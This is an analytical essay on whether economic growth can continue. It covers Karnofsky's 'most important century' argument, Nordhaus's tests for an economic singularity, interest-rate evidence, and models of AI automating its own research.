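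According to *This can go on pt 2*, the gamble is a bad test. Output per person in the Roman Empire was about a fiftieth of the modern American level, so by the same reasoning an American should accept a 50 in 51 chance of death to avoid living in ancient Rome, but hardly anyone would. The gamble assumes that happiness rises in proportion to output and that willingness to risk death rises in proportion to happiness, and both assumptions look false.

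This objection works against the gamble, but it also shows a difference between two meanings of growth. Karnofsky says he means growth in whatever is valuable about output, and sets other kinds aside for another debate. Official statistics instead compare each year's goods with the previous year's at recent prices, then link the comparisons. Such a series could rise by a factor of 10^70 over thousands of years without anybody valuing the last year's goods 10^70 times as much as the first year's. So his argument is stronger as a claim about human welfare than about measured GDP.

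*This can go on pt 2* also warns against trusting intuitions about atoms, since a single hydrogen atom could in theory store 4 million bits of information. But even if each bit could support a whole world economy, that would allow only about 770 more years of 2% growth. The essay also calls it odd that physics should set a maximum on value, because there would then have to be a best possible thing. This is less odd than it seems, because a finite amount of matter and energy has a finite number of distinguishable arrangements. For anyone with fixed preferences, one of them must be at least as good as all the others, though we can't learn from physics how good it is.

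Karnofsky says the argument was "never meant to be a mathematical proof" and that 2% growth for 10,000 years is possible in theory. But he asks why anyone would expect it, when the trend is only a couple of hundred years old. He thinks people who learned to create such astronomical value would probably approach the limit in a burst, rather than improve by 2% a year for millennia.

### Stagnation, explosion or collapse

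Karnofsky describes three main ways in which today's growth could end:

- In stagnation, growth gradually slows until the economy stops getting larger.
- In an explosion, growth speeds up until it reaches physical limits. Output could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for about 20.
- In a collapse, a catastrophe such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster destroys so much that growth never returns to today's level. Human extinction is the extreme case.

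A reader objected that the economy must get bigger, get smaller, stay the same or do something else, so Karnofsky's list of possible futures covers nearly everything and can't be evidence for anything. The list does exclude the future most people assume, in which growth stays near 2% indefinitely. But the arithmetic is no reason to think any one of the remaining futures is more likely than another.

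In 2021 Karnofsky thought stagnation wasn't the most likely outcome, partly because Roodman's projection put an explosion "right on trend". He was more cautious in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* (2023), saying he didn't expect such an explosion by default because the old feedback loop between wealth and population had broken. On his account, stagnation seems more likely than explosion unless AI repairs the loop.

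Stagnation could also be very mild. *This can go on pt 1* describes a "simmer scenario" in which growth falls to between 0.2 and 0.5% a year and stays there for 25,000 years, until people can reach another galaxy. Output would still double every 140 to 350 years. If an invention as important as the computer now arrives every 50 years, which the essay labels a guess, one would arrive every 500 years at the lower rate. Change would continue, but no century would be especially important.

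The growth rates in this scenario are slightly too low. They fit a limit of 10^57 atoms, roughly the number in the solar system, while the galaxy's 10^70 atoms would allow 0.65% a year for 25,000 years. The larger problem comes afterwards, because any galaxy within 25,000 light-years is a small neighbour of the Milky Way that would add little matter. The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is 2.5 million light-years away. If people had to wait 2.5 million years for new supplies, the limit of 10^70 atoms would allow average growth of only 0.006% a year, about as slow as before 5000 BCE.

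Still, the arithmetic is consistent with growth slowing gradually over tens of thousands of years. When Patel raised this possibility, Karnofsky replied that the two centuries of 2% growth would still be the fastest-changing period in human history, although "not by a ton". That seems right, but in that case today's growth could end without any dramatic event.

### The "most important century" thesis

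Karnofsky wrote *This Can't Go On* for a series arguing that this could be the most important century ever for humanity. The arithmetic supports only a small part of that claim. If 2% growth were equally likely to end in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance that it would end in the next hundred years would be about 1.2%. Karnofsky therefore needs further premises, which he summarises on his blog in Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*:

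- AI can eventually do everything people do to advance science and technology. Karnofsky calls such a system PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement".
- Developers will probably build it this century. He puts the chance above 50%.
- It would restore the feedback loop between resources and ideas, so that technology advanced extremely fast and soon allowed people or their successors to spread through the galaxy.
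- The resulting civilisation could be stable for billions of years, so decisions made around the time of its creation would have lasting effects.
- People alive now can influence how this goes.

One of his examples for the third and fourth premises is "digital people", conscious people who exist as software. They could be copied, run at different speeds and placed in environments that somebody else controls. Such control could make a society extremely stable, whether good or terrible.

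In the series' appendices, as listed on Cold Takes, Karnofsky names two weak points: full automation and "lock-in", meaning that a society's values become permanent. Lock-in matters because fast growth alone wouldn't make this century the most important. If AI transformed the economy but later generations could still change course, a later century might matter more.

In the 2023 interview, Karnofsky said the material on growth is only a response to people who reject the AI claim because it sounds too strange. If this is a random century out of a million, raising the probability that it is the most important one to 20% requires evidence 250,000 times more likely if it is the most important than if it is not. If it is one of only 80 candidates, the evidence has to be only about 20 times more likely.

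This reasoning assumes that the most important century will be one of the fastest-growing, which can't be established from the arithmetic. A slow-growing society might make the decision that matters most. Karnofsky also conceded in the interview that, judged by growth alone, this century looks less special than the last one or two. The philosopher William MacAskill argues for much lower starting odds that this century is the most important.

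Living near the beginning of an era is also different from living at its turning point. 80,000 Hours' *This could be the most important century* argues that our time is remarkable whether or not growth lasts. If growth soon stops, we live in a very short period of rapid change, and if it continues for thousands of years, we are among the first members of a vast civilisation. Karnofsky adds that on a timeline of cosmic history, expansion into the galaxy would appear at the same point whether it began in 100 or 100,000 years.

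That is true, but such a timeline is too coarse to show much about this century. On a chart of the universe's history 2,000 pixels wide, each pixel would cover about 7 million years, so everyone alive today would share a pixel with some of the first apes to walk upright. The timeline may persuade a reader that the era is unusual, but anyone deciding whether to prepare for AI now needs evidence on the scale of decades.

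### If the historical data mean something else

In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky calls the historical data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with steadily accelerating growth. If better data showed a few separate growth modes instead, he would replace Roodman's projection with Hanson's, which also predicts a dramatic change within about a century. Even a fairly slow new mode, with output doubling every two years, would last only 40 years if it ended after 20 doublings.

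Karnofsky says his conclusions would then "still look about right", but the arguments for them would be somewhat weaker. Separate growth modes would still show that growth rates can change greatly, which counters the demand for exceptional proof of any forecast that departs from steady growth. The theoretical case for AI speeding up growth would lose some historical support, but economists derive it from models rather than from ancient data.

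Karnofsky probably understates the loss. He admits there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a pattern, and Hanson inferred one from only two economic transitions. He also doesn't consider that industrialisation may have been a single increase whose effects are now fading, which is consistent with the slowdown since the 1960s. If so, the atoms calculation would still hold, but history would be evidence for stagnation.

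One of his readers proposed a different explanation, that output above bare subsistence has always grown at a constant rate but was too small to notice for most of history. The usual estimates contradict this. If subsistence costs $400 per person in 1990 prices, the surplus grew about 0.2% a year from the year 1 to 1820 and about 2.7% a year from then until 2019.

### The 2025 interview on "peak progress"

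By August 2025 Karnofsky was working on safety policy at the AI company Anthropic. Clearer Thinking's *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* (2025) discussed whether society had reached "peak progress". Podcasts Distilled's *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* (2025), a third-party summary, reports that he again ruled out thousands of years of growth at a few percent a year. According to the summary, this would require hundreds of today's economies per atom after 10,000 years. This figure is far too low, since even 2% annual growth would require about 10^16.

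Karnofsky also accepted that research gets harder as a field matures, but he thought having many more minds working on problems, possibly through AI, could outweigh this. So his answer to whether progress has peaked depends mostly on AI. If AI can't supply those minds, the growing difficulty of research is a reason to expect slower progress.

Podcasts Distilled also reports his guess that AI would take only 6 to 12 months to go from matching the best human AI research teams to superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded a month earlier, he said that humanity was handling the arrival of human-level AI about as badly as possible. His sense of urgency comes from these views about AI rather than from the limit on growth.

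## Nordhaus's tests for an approaching growth explosion

Karnofsky's forecast depends on AI making the whole economy grow faster. If that starts to happen, it should eventually show up in economic statistics. In 2015 William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who traced the falling cost of computation, worked out which signs to look for. He revised his paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, before publishing it in 2021, and he concluded in every version that a growth explosion was not near. Newer data give little reason to change that conclusion. But his tests mostly measure how ordinary computers have affected the economy, and AI's effects may be different.

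### When cheap computing speeds up growth

Cheaper computing adds little to total output if food, housing and nursing still take as much labour and material as before. The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far buyers switch to something as its relative price falls. If the price of computing falls 10% relative to everything else and the elasticity is 1.25, people use about 12.5% more computing relative to other things, so relative spending on it rises by about 2.5%. If the elasticity is 0.75, they use only 7.5% more, and relative spending falls by 2.5%.

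Over many decades, the elasticity of substitution between inputs determines how fast the economy grows. If it is above one, the fastest-improving input takes a rising share of spending, so its improvement adds more and more to growth. If it is below one, that input's share shrinks towards zero and the slower-improving inputs hold growth back. If it is exactly one, the shares and the growth rate stay constant.

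Nordhaus first tested consumer spending. The economist William Baumol had argued that industries where productivity hardly rises, such as live theatre, take a growing share of spending and drag down overall growth. Nordhaus looked for the opposite pattern in 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929. On average, the categories whose prices fell fastest lost a little of their share of spending, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

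Computers did better than the average product. Their share of consumption rose from about 2.0% to 2.6% in a decade, as an elasticity of 1.25 would predict, but this adds only about 0.06 percentage points to annual growth. However readily people switch between products, consumption can't grow faster than the fastest-improving one, so only substitution in production could make growth rise without limit.

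The economist John Quiggin thinks information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant for decades because the elasticity of demand for computation has been very close to one. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), he accepts that AI might take over the economy, but considers it slightly more likely that AI will transform fields such as coding and mathematics while leaving others largely unaffected.

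### The simulated explosion

In Nordhaus's production model, labour and "information capital" together make all output. The growth rate is

growth of output = capital's share × growth of effective capital + labour's share × growth of labour

Effective capital is the amount of capital multiplied by its quality. Nordhaus holds labour constant, lets quality improve by 10% a year and sets the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 1.25. Better capital raises output, and the economy invests a fixed fraction of that output in more capital. Because the elasticity is above one, capital's share of income also rises, so its fast growth contributes more to output growth.

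In his run, growth goes off the chart after about 70 years. The table below comes from a simpler run of the same equations, in which capital begins with 30% of income and grows as fast as output. Its timing differs somewhat from his. The last two columns change only the elasticity.

| Year | Capital's share, elasticity 1.25 | Growth, % a year | Capital's share, elasticity 0.75 | Growth, % a year |
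|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 4.3 | 30% | 4.3 |
| 20 | 43% | 6.5 | 14% | 1.9 |
| 40 | 59% | 11 | 7% | 0.8 |
| 60 | 77% | 20 | 3% | 0.4 |
| 70 | 86% | 29 | 2% | 0.2 |

Both economies have the same brilliant engineers, who improve capital by 10% every year. One explodes and the other nearly stops growing.

Wages also grow explosively in Nordhaus's simulation, with growth reaching 200% a year by year 80. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, but the economy grows much faster than that share shrinks. He notes that almost all income would then go to the owners of capital, so how most people fared would depend on politics and taxes.

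### Six tests and their results

Nordhaus tested the model against American data ending between 2012 and 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now tracks twelve indicators, some based on his. It rates each as contradictory, neutral, mild or strong evidence of a transformation. The table uses its July 2026 ratings.

| Test | Sign of an explosion | Nordhaus's finding | His verdict | Latest evidence |
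|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above one | Close to one | Ambiguous | Not tracked, for lack of timely estimates; no change |
| Productivity growth | Rising | 1.0% a year in 2000–14, well below the 1950s peak | Negative | Neutral; no change |
| Capital's share of income | Rising | Up by nearly half a point a year since 2000 | Positive | Strong, as the old rise continues; no change |
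| Ratio of capital to output | Rising ever faster | Fell 0.2% a year in 2000–12 | Negative | Not tracked, because the lab disputes the predicted direction |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising | Software and research up, computing equipment down | Positive | Strong for software and research; mild for equipment, which has recovered |
| Productivity gains that the statistics miss | Fast gains in industries that use computers | No general acceleration | Negative | Not tracked, for lack of regular data; no change |

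The clearest change is in computing equipment. Information-processing equipment fell from 4.5% of private capital in 1990 to 3.7% in 2012, which surprised Nordhaus. The lab measures it as a share of business equipment rather than of all private capital, and finds that this share has returned to its early-2000s level. That strengthens a test that was already positive.

The elasticity test matters most because the model needs an elasticity above one, but its results are unclear. Nordhaus's estimates for the years since 1948 range from 0.66 to 1.12. They are above one if he assumes technology favours capital and labour equally, and below one if he allows a steady bias towards either. Published studies also disagree. One found 0.7 for American manufacturing, and another found about 1.25 using international data.

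Nordhaus also made rough estimates for computing alone. Over the whole period since 1929, information capital seems to have replaced other capital fairly easily. But for 2000 to 2015, he estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.60 for computers and 1.25 for software. Computers kept getting cheaper, yet firms spent a smaller share of their capital on them.

The last test checks whether faulty statistics hide a boom. If airlines bought much better computers than the statistics recorded, they would seem to produce more from the same inputs, and their measured total factor productivity would jump. Nordhaus found few such jumps between 1987 and 2014. Only the computer and electronics industry stood out, with productivity growth of nearly 8% a year.

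This check can't detect gains that go straight to consumers, so Nordhaus estimated those separately. Information technology bought by consumers makes up about 2.5% of GDP. He assumes that the statistics understate its productivity growth by at most 10 percentage points a year, and puts the resulting effect on the whole economy at 0.025 points. This is an arithmetic error, since 2.5% of 10 points is 0.25 points. The corrected effect isn't negligible, but it is still much smaller than the productivity slowdown after 2005.

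The measurement problem could get worse. Khanna (2026), in *Now you see it, now you don't*, reports that the Nobel laureate Michael Spence thinks the biggest economic transformation in history may barely appear in the statistics. If he is right, the tests based on output and productivity could stay negative throughout the transformation. Tests based on shares of income or spending would be less vulnerable.

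### How Nordhaus dated the explosion

Nordhaus defines a growth explosion as growth above 20% a year. In his simulation, the economy reaches that rate when capital's share of income passes about 80%. The actual share was around 40% in 2015 and rising by 0.47 percentage points a year. At that pace, he estimates it would reach 80% in 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital's share would take more than a century to reach the same level.

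He admits that extending these trends is primitive, and his method gives too late a date even for an economy that follows his own model. In the run above, capital's share rises from 30% to 43% in the first 20 years. A straight line from there reaches 80% after another 55 years, but the simulated economy gets there in about 44, because the feedback speeds up.

The extrapolation could also be wrong in the other direction. Capital's share may have risen for reasons unrelated to computers, such as higher housing costs or errors in measuring income. A trend with those causes wouldn't lead to a growth explosion in 2100 or at any other date.

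In an online discussion of the paper, one reader thought that such economic arguments put the chance of an explosion by 2100 below 50%, but too high to ignore. The same reader argued that periods of slow growth tend to persist, so the stagnation of recent decades should push Roodman's projection back by at least 20 to 40 years. This reader did not find Nordhaus's method more trustworthy than Roodman's, because it relies on a small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions. Another reader thought that each model was more detailed in its own way, since Roodman's allows for chance while Nordhaus's makes more assumptions about how inputs combine. Nordhaus gives no probability, which makes the two models hard to combine.

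### Would the tests give early warning?

According to the published introduction, reproduced in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), the tests "can give early warning signs". In Nordhaus's model, the test based on capital's share does. That share rises 13 percentage points in the first 20 years of the run above, when growth is still 6.5% and four decades away from reaching 20%. The productivity test gives much less warning, because rising productivity growth is already an early stage of the explosion.

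The weakness in this warning is its assumption of a fixed elasticity. In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson responded to the 2015 draft, which tested capital goods prices and wage growth instead of the elasticity and mismeasurement, but four of that draft's six tests also failed. Hanson added that the best estimates put the elasticity below one, which would rule the mechanism out. He noted that other models could still produce an explosion, and he asked whether anyone could find a simple model that fitted the data better.

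*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) describes a different route to an explosion, though its model is theoretical and doesn't provide the better fit Hanson requested. The model divides the economy into many tasks. A machine can fully replace a worker at a task once it is good enough, but the tasks may be poor substitutes for one another, as surgery is for plumbing. Doing a task generates data that make machines better at it and sometimes at related tasks, so machines take over more tasks over time.

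An economist studying this economy at any given moment could find an elasticity below one, because the tasks that still need people hold back the rest. But with enough automation and investment, output would explode in finite time, and wages would stagnate rather than soar. A failed elasticity test or slow wage growth therefore doesn't rule out this kind of explosion.

In the capital-output test, it is also unclear whether a rising or falling ratio would signal an explosion. The Stanford lab argues that each unit of capital would produce more and more during an explosion, so the ratio of capital to output would fall. In Nordhaus's model, the ratio rises quickly at first if capital is adjusted for quality ("effective capital"), but falls if it is not.

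The lab rates two indicators as strong evidence, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital, but neither rating shows that anything sped up when AI arrived. The lab fits a trend to each indicator up to 2019, then compares the latest value with simulations of what chance would produce if the trend had gone flat in 2010. A value above 95% of the simulated results counts as strong evidence, and one between 80% and 95% as mild. An indicator can therefore be rated strong just by continuing an old trend, as both of these did.

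In July 2026, two of the twelve indicators were strong, four mild and six neutral. If nothing had changed since 2010 and the indicators were independent, two or three would be mild or strong by chance. Six were, but several of them measure overlapping things. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

One of its added indicators measures the mechanism more directly, by tracking the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital across the whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would be making machines with no paid human labor, from raw materials onward. For electronics, this share is flat or falling slightly.

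None of these tests gives much warning of a growth explosion. In the *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), Stanford Digital Economy Lab director Erik Brynjolfsson warns against relying on lagging indicators of AI's effects. Yet in its tracker, the lab deliberately favours direct measures of economic impact over leading indicators, which it considers more speculative.

### From AI use to finished products

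Measures of AI use change before productivity does. As of August 2026, the share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* reports that some surveys of workers show use at work still climbing towards 50%, while another shows a recent fall. American firms expect little further increase, unlike firms in Britain, Germany and Australia.

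AI's effect on productivity depends more on how much people use it than on whether they use it. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate that generative AI was used in 4.1% of American work hours in late 2024 and 5.7% by mid-2025. If AI made the hours in the mid-2025 share 25% more productive, a generous assumption, total output would be about 1.4% higher. That would be a one-time gain unless use kept spreading or the tools kept improving.

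Software should be the easiest place to find larger effects. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. The gap between coding and releases could arise if writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while testing, design and review take as long as before. The total time would then fall by 23%, so a team could release 30% more. Even if AI wrote code instantly, the team could release only 56% more.

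This is a small-scale example of low substitution. The limit would disappear if AI learned to do the other work too, so the result applies only to current tools and ways of working.

Brynjolfsson is more optimistic about the recent data. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as firms began to benefit from earlier investment. Brynjolfsson's own lab rates labour productivity as neutral, with no break from recent levels. Both assessments can be right, because one good year has little effect on a test designed to filter out ordinary fluctuations.

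### What interest rates imply

Financial markets might give earlier warning, because investors act on what they expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to die soon. Either expectation should push up real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. In a standard model,

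real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × growth of consumption

Here γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, impatience is 1%, and people expect 2% growth with no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If they expect 30% growth, it is 31%. Chow and his co-authors also found that countries tend to have higher real rates when forecasters expect faster growth. Since long-term rates were far below such levels, they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI in the next few decades.

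Nordhaus writes that real interest rates would fall to zero in a growth explosion. But his equations imply that they would rise, because each unit of capital would produce more every year and so earn a higher return.

To measure interest rates, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds. It raised its rating from neutral in its June edition to mild in July, though both editions gave the same explanation, that rates are high but not clearly outside their historical range. It is doubtful that AI caused the increase in the yield, which rose from about −1% at the end of 2021 to about 1.5% a year later. Most of that rise came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation.

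Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for AI's effect more directly in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). They examined US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, this means investors lowered their growth forecasts or came to think that extreme outcomes, such as extinction or vast abundance, were less likely. However, the study covered few releases, and other news also moves bond prices over several weeks.

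Interest rates are also surprisingly insensitive to a modest chance of an explosion. With the figures above, a 10% chance that growth jumps from 2% to 30% after ten years should raise the yield on a 30-year bond only from 3% to about 3.35%. The bond keeps its full value in the 90% of cases without an explosion, and those cases determine most of its price. Even a 50% chance would raise the yield only to about 5.3%. A ten-year bond's yield would hardly change, because the bond pays out before the explosion begins. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't consider an explosion nearly certain, but only weak evidence that they have ruled one out.

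Interest rates could also stay low for other reasons. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, even if they also expect the economy to boom. And investors who foresee an explosion have little reason to correct bond prices, because they would profit only after the explosion had made everyone rich or killed them.

Company investment gives a different reading of expectations. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter note that the five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, and argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. In their model, the investment expected through 2027 is justified only if a boom makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. The firms may be wrong, and even if they are right, the effect on total output depends on how readily AI can replace everything else.

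## Whether automated research would make growth accelerate again

In 2021 Davidson asked whether economics gives any strong reason to doubt that AI could transform the economy this century. His colleague Cotra put the chance of transformative AI at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Davidson concluded that more than a century of steady 2% growth isn't strong evidence against her forecast, and that growth above 30% a year by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain". Economists have since studied the narrower question of whether AI could speed up AI research enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. The latest estimates suggest that it can't yet, but they are rough and rely partly on figures from AI companies.

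### When output can buy researchers

Davidson argues that AI could restore the feedback loop between output, population and ideas, which falling birth rates broke around 1880. If AI systems could do research as well as people, people could spend extra output on more AI systems, which would find more ideas. He thinks we should expect growth to accelerate again, because it accelerated under the old loop.

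He takes the steady 2% growth rate seriously as evidence against another acceleration. But in the models he finds most plausible, that steadiness depends on a growing number of human researchers. Population growth is slowing, so those models don't support 2% growth for the rest of the century either.

His other main argument concerns production. In standard growth models, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, because the workers are already busy with the machines they have. If machines could replace workers completely, this limit would disappear, and output invested in machines would keep producing more output to invest.

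A rough calculation shows how much work AI would have to take over for growth to accelerate. Suppose the human workforce is fixed, research effort rises in line with output, and a share a of income goes to machines. A 1% improvement in technology then eventually raises output by 1/(1 − a) percent, because the extra output pays for more machines. In the idea production function with λ at 1, growth accelerates if 1/(1 − a) is larger than β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β at 3.4, the estimate for the US economy, the machines' share of income would have to be more than 71%. It is now about 40%. On these assumptions, automating research alone would not make growth accelerate, and AI would have to do much of the other work too.

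### The condition for AI to speed up its own progress

The requirement may be easier to meet within AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) examine whether AI could compress years of its own progress into months. They focus on software because a developer can use a better model for research almost immediately, while new chips and factories take years.

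One estimate of how many AI researchers a company could run starts with OpenAI's computing power, which is enough to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In one set of research tasks with a time limit of eight hours, models used about 500,000 tokens. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. The calculation assumes that AI has become as good as the best human researchers and costs no more to run than today's models.

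Chan and colleagues then apply the idea production function, with its growth rate of L^λ / A^β, to AI software. A is now the quality of the software and L the research effort spent on it. Once AI does all the research, L is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as A rises only if λ is greater than β, or in other words if

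r = λ/β > 1

If r is below one, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, and progress slows. If r is exactly one, progress continues at a constant rate. If r is above one, progress accelerates hyperbolically, as in von Foerster's equation for population. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below one eventually, as software approaches physical limits.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r in 2025 from the history of three areas of AI research. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, so the data in those areas are consistent with progress that fades.

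Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then AI is progressing more than ten times as fast as at the start.

A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes yearly progress 2.6 times as large, while economists usually assume that it at most doubles. This is likely because developers were adding chips as well as researchers, and part of the chips' contribution is counted as the researchers'. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the estimate of r too high. If λ is really 1 and r is still about 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months instead of 17. If the chips contributed a lot, r could be below 1, in which case there would be no lasting speed-up.

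Other errors could make estimates of r too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published in each area, which leaves out work in neighbouring fields. Most estimates also omit improvements that developers make to a model after its main training, and this omission would make r too low. And r equates better AI with more AI, although a thousand mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one.

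Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, show how much the uncertainty about r affects the timing. They chose a probability distribution that matches the range from 0.73 to 2.09, which gives a 74% chance that r is above one. When r is above one, the model takes more than 17 months to reach infinity in half of the cases, more than five years in 15% and more than ten years in 7%. In the slow cases, r is barely above one, so each doubling is only slightly faster than the last. All of these percentages depend on the distribution they chose.

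### How strong the feedback is now

AI doesn't yet do all AI research, so we can't tell from the value of r whether progress is already self-sustaining. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* addresses this question by measuring AI ability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and examining how much each extra point must raise research productivity for progress to keep accelerating without growth in human labour or compute.

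Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also roughly tripled, so a 1% increase in research effort seems to bring a 1% gain in efficiency. The index rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The loop therefore sustains itself only if each one-point gain, such as the one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8, raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

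The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, because 1.09^16 is about 4. A gain of 15% a point would have made them about nine times as productive.

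The economists think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4% per point. Labour is also only one input to research, so even a fourfold gain in what people get done would raise total research effort by less than that.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain. It depends on algorithms improving threefold a year, and one estimate from 2026 is tenfold. If that estimate is right and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%. A gain of 9% a point would already be enough, but the lower survey figures would still fall short.

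The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and according to the paper, the current value is probably higher and still rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A self-sustaining acceleration could therefore begin soon even if the average so far is well below the threshold.

These figures also cast some doubt on Ho and Whitfill's estimates. The gain in efficiency from extra research effort plays the same role as r, and here it is only about 1. That value counts experimental compute as part of research effort. If the number of chips were fixed, it would be lower, so automating all the researchers might not be enough to make growth accelerate.

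### What the laboratories report about themselves

AI companies publish several measures of how much of their research AI now does:

- Anthropic says AI wrote more than 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025.
- It also says that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August.
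- OpenAI measured 3.1 days of AI agents' running time for every human workday by mid-August 2026. In July it said that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.
- Google says its staff use AI in almost all work that involves writing code, designing systems or coming up with research ideas.

The companies reported all of this themselves, and they have a commercial interest in seeming to be ahead. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work AI was leading. Several of Chan's co-authors work at OpenAI or Anthropic, though others are academics with no such tie.

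The measures are also only indirect indicators of research progress. An agent can run for three days and produce nothing useful, and a company can merge more code without learning more about AI. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, while its staff estimated their own productivity gain at about fourfold. The gain is smaller still if outside surveys are more accurate. Li and colleagues similarly say that OpenAI's figures are not estimates of research effort or of r.

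Still, every measure increased, and the increases are too large for presentation alone to explain. The companies also report failures. For example, according to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI found that GPT-6 could not solve some research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

### Tasks that can't be sped up

The main economic argument against explosive growth is that the slowest tasks hold back everything else. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed this argument in 2017. They found that AI could in principle produce infinite growth by replacing people in research, but that sectors which are hard to improve keep growth within bounds, according to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026). In a 2026 model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, AI can automate tasks in both research and production, but the tasks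 are poor substitutes for one another, so the slowly improving human ones limit growth.

Testing and review limit the gains from faster coding in the same way, but the limit can rise if AI takes over those tasks too. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI learns to do 90 hours of the work a hundred times as fast. The project now takes 10.9 hours, so research is about nine times as fast. If AI then takes over nine of the last 10 hours, the project takes about two hours and research is 50 times as fast. If it takes over the final hour as well, research is 100 times as fast, and any further increase in the AI's speed makes research faster by the same proportion. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek showed in 2026 that an explosion is possible in theory despite such bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

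The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how long people will keep the last few tasks, and Chan and colleagues admit that nobody has good data on which tasks those will be. Many researchers expect one of them to be judging which experiments are worth running, but some evidence suggests otherwise. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, Claude Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time, up from half the time for its 2025 models. But Anthropic ran this test itself, and choosing a good next step is easier than deciding what a whole team should work on for a year.

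Progress could also come in spurts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of code that already runs chips at half their maximum efficiency, which AI can improve by a factor of two at most. AI is likely to be best at improvements that a computer can check easily, and progress would slow again once those ran out.

### Experiments need chips and time

Even perfect AI researchers would have to test their ideas, and tests use compute. By one estimate, experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and the final training of its models used 10%. If researchers can learn what works only by running experiments that grow in proportion to the largest models, a fixed stock of chips can't support explosive progress. Better algorithms don't solve this, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and for the largest models by the same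 proportion.

Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and that AI might find better ways to do this. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how much extra researchers can make up for missing compute, but their results were inconclusive.

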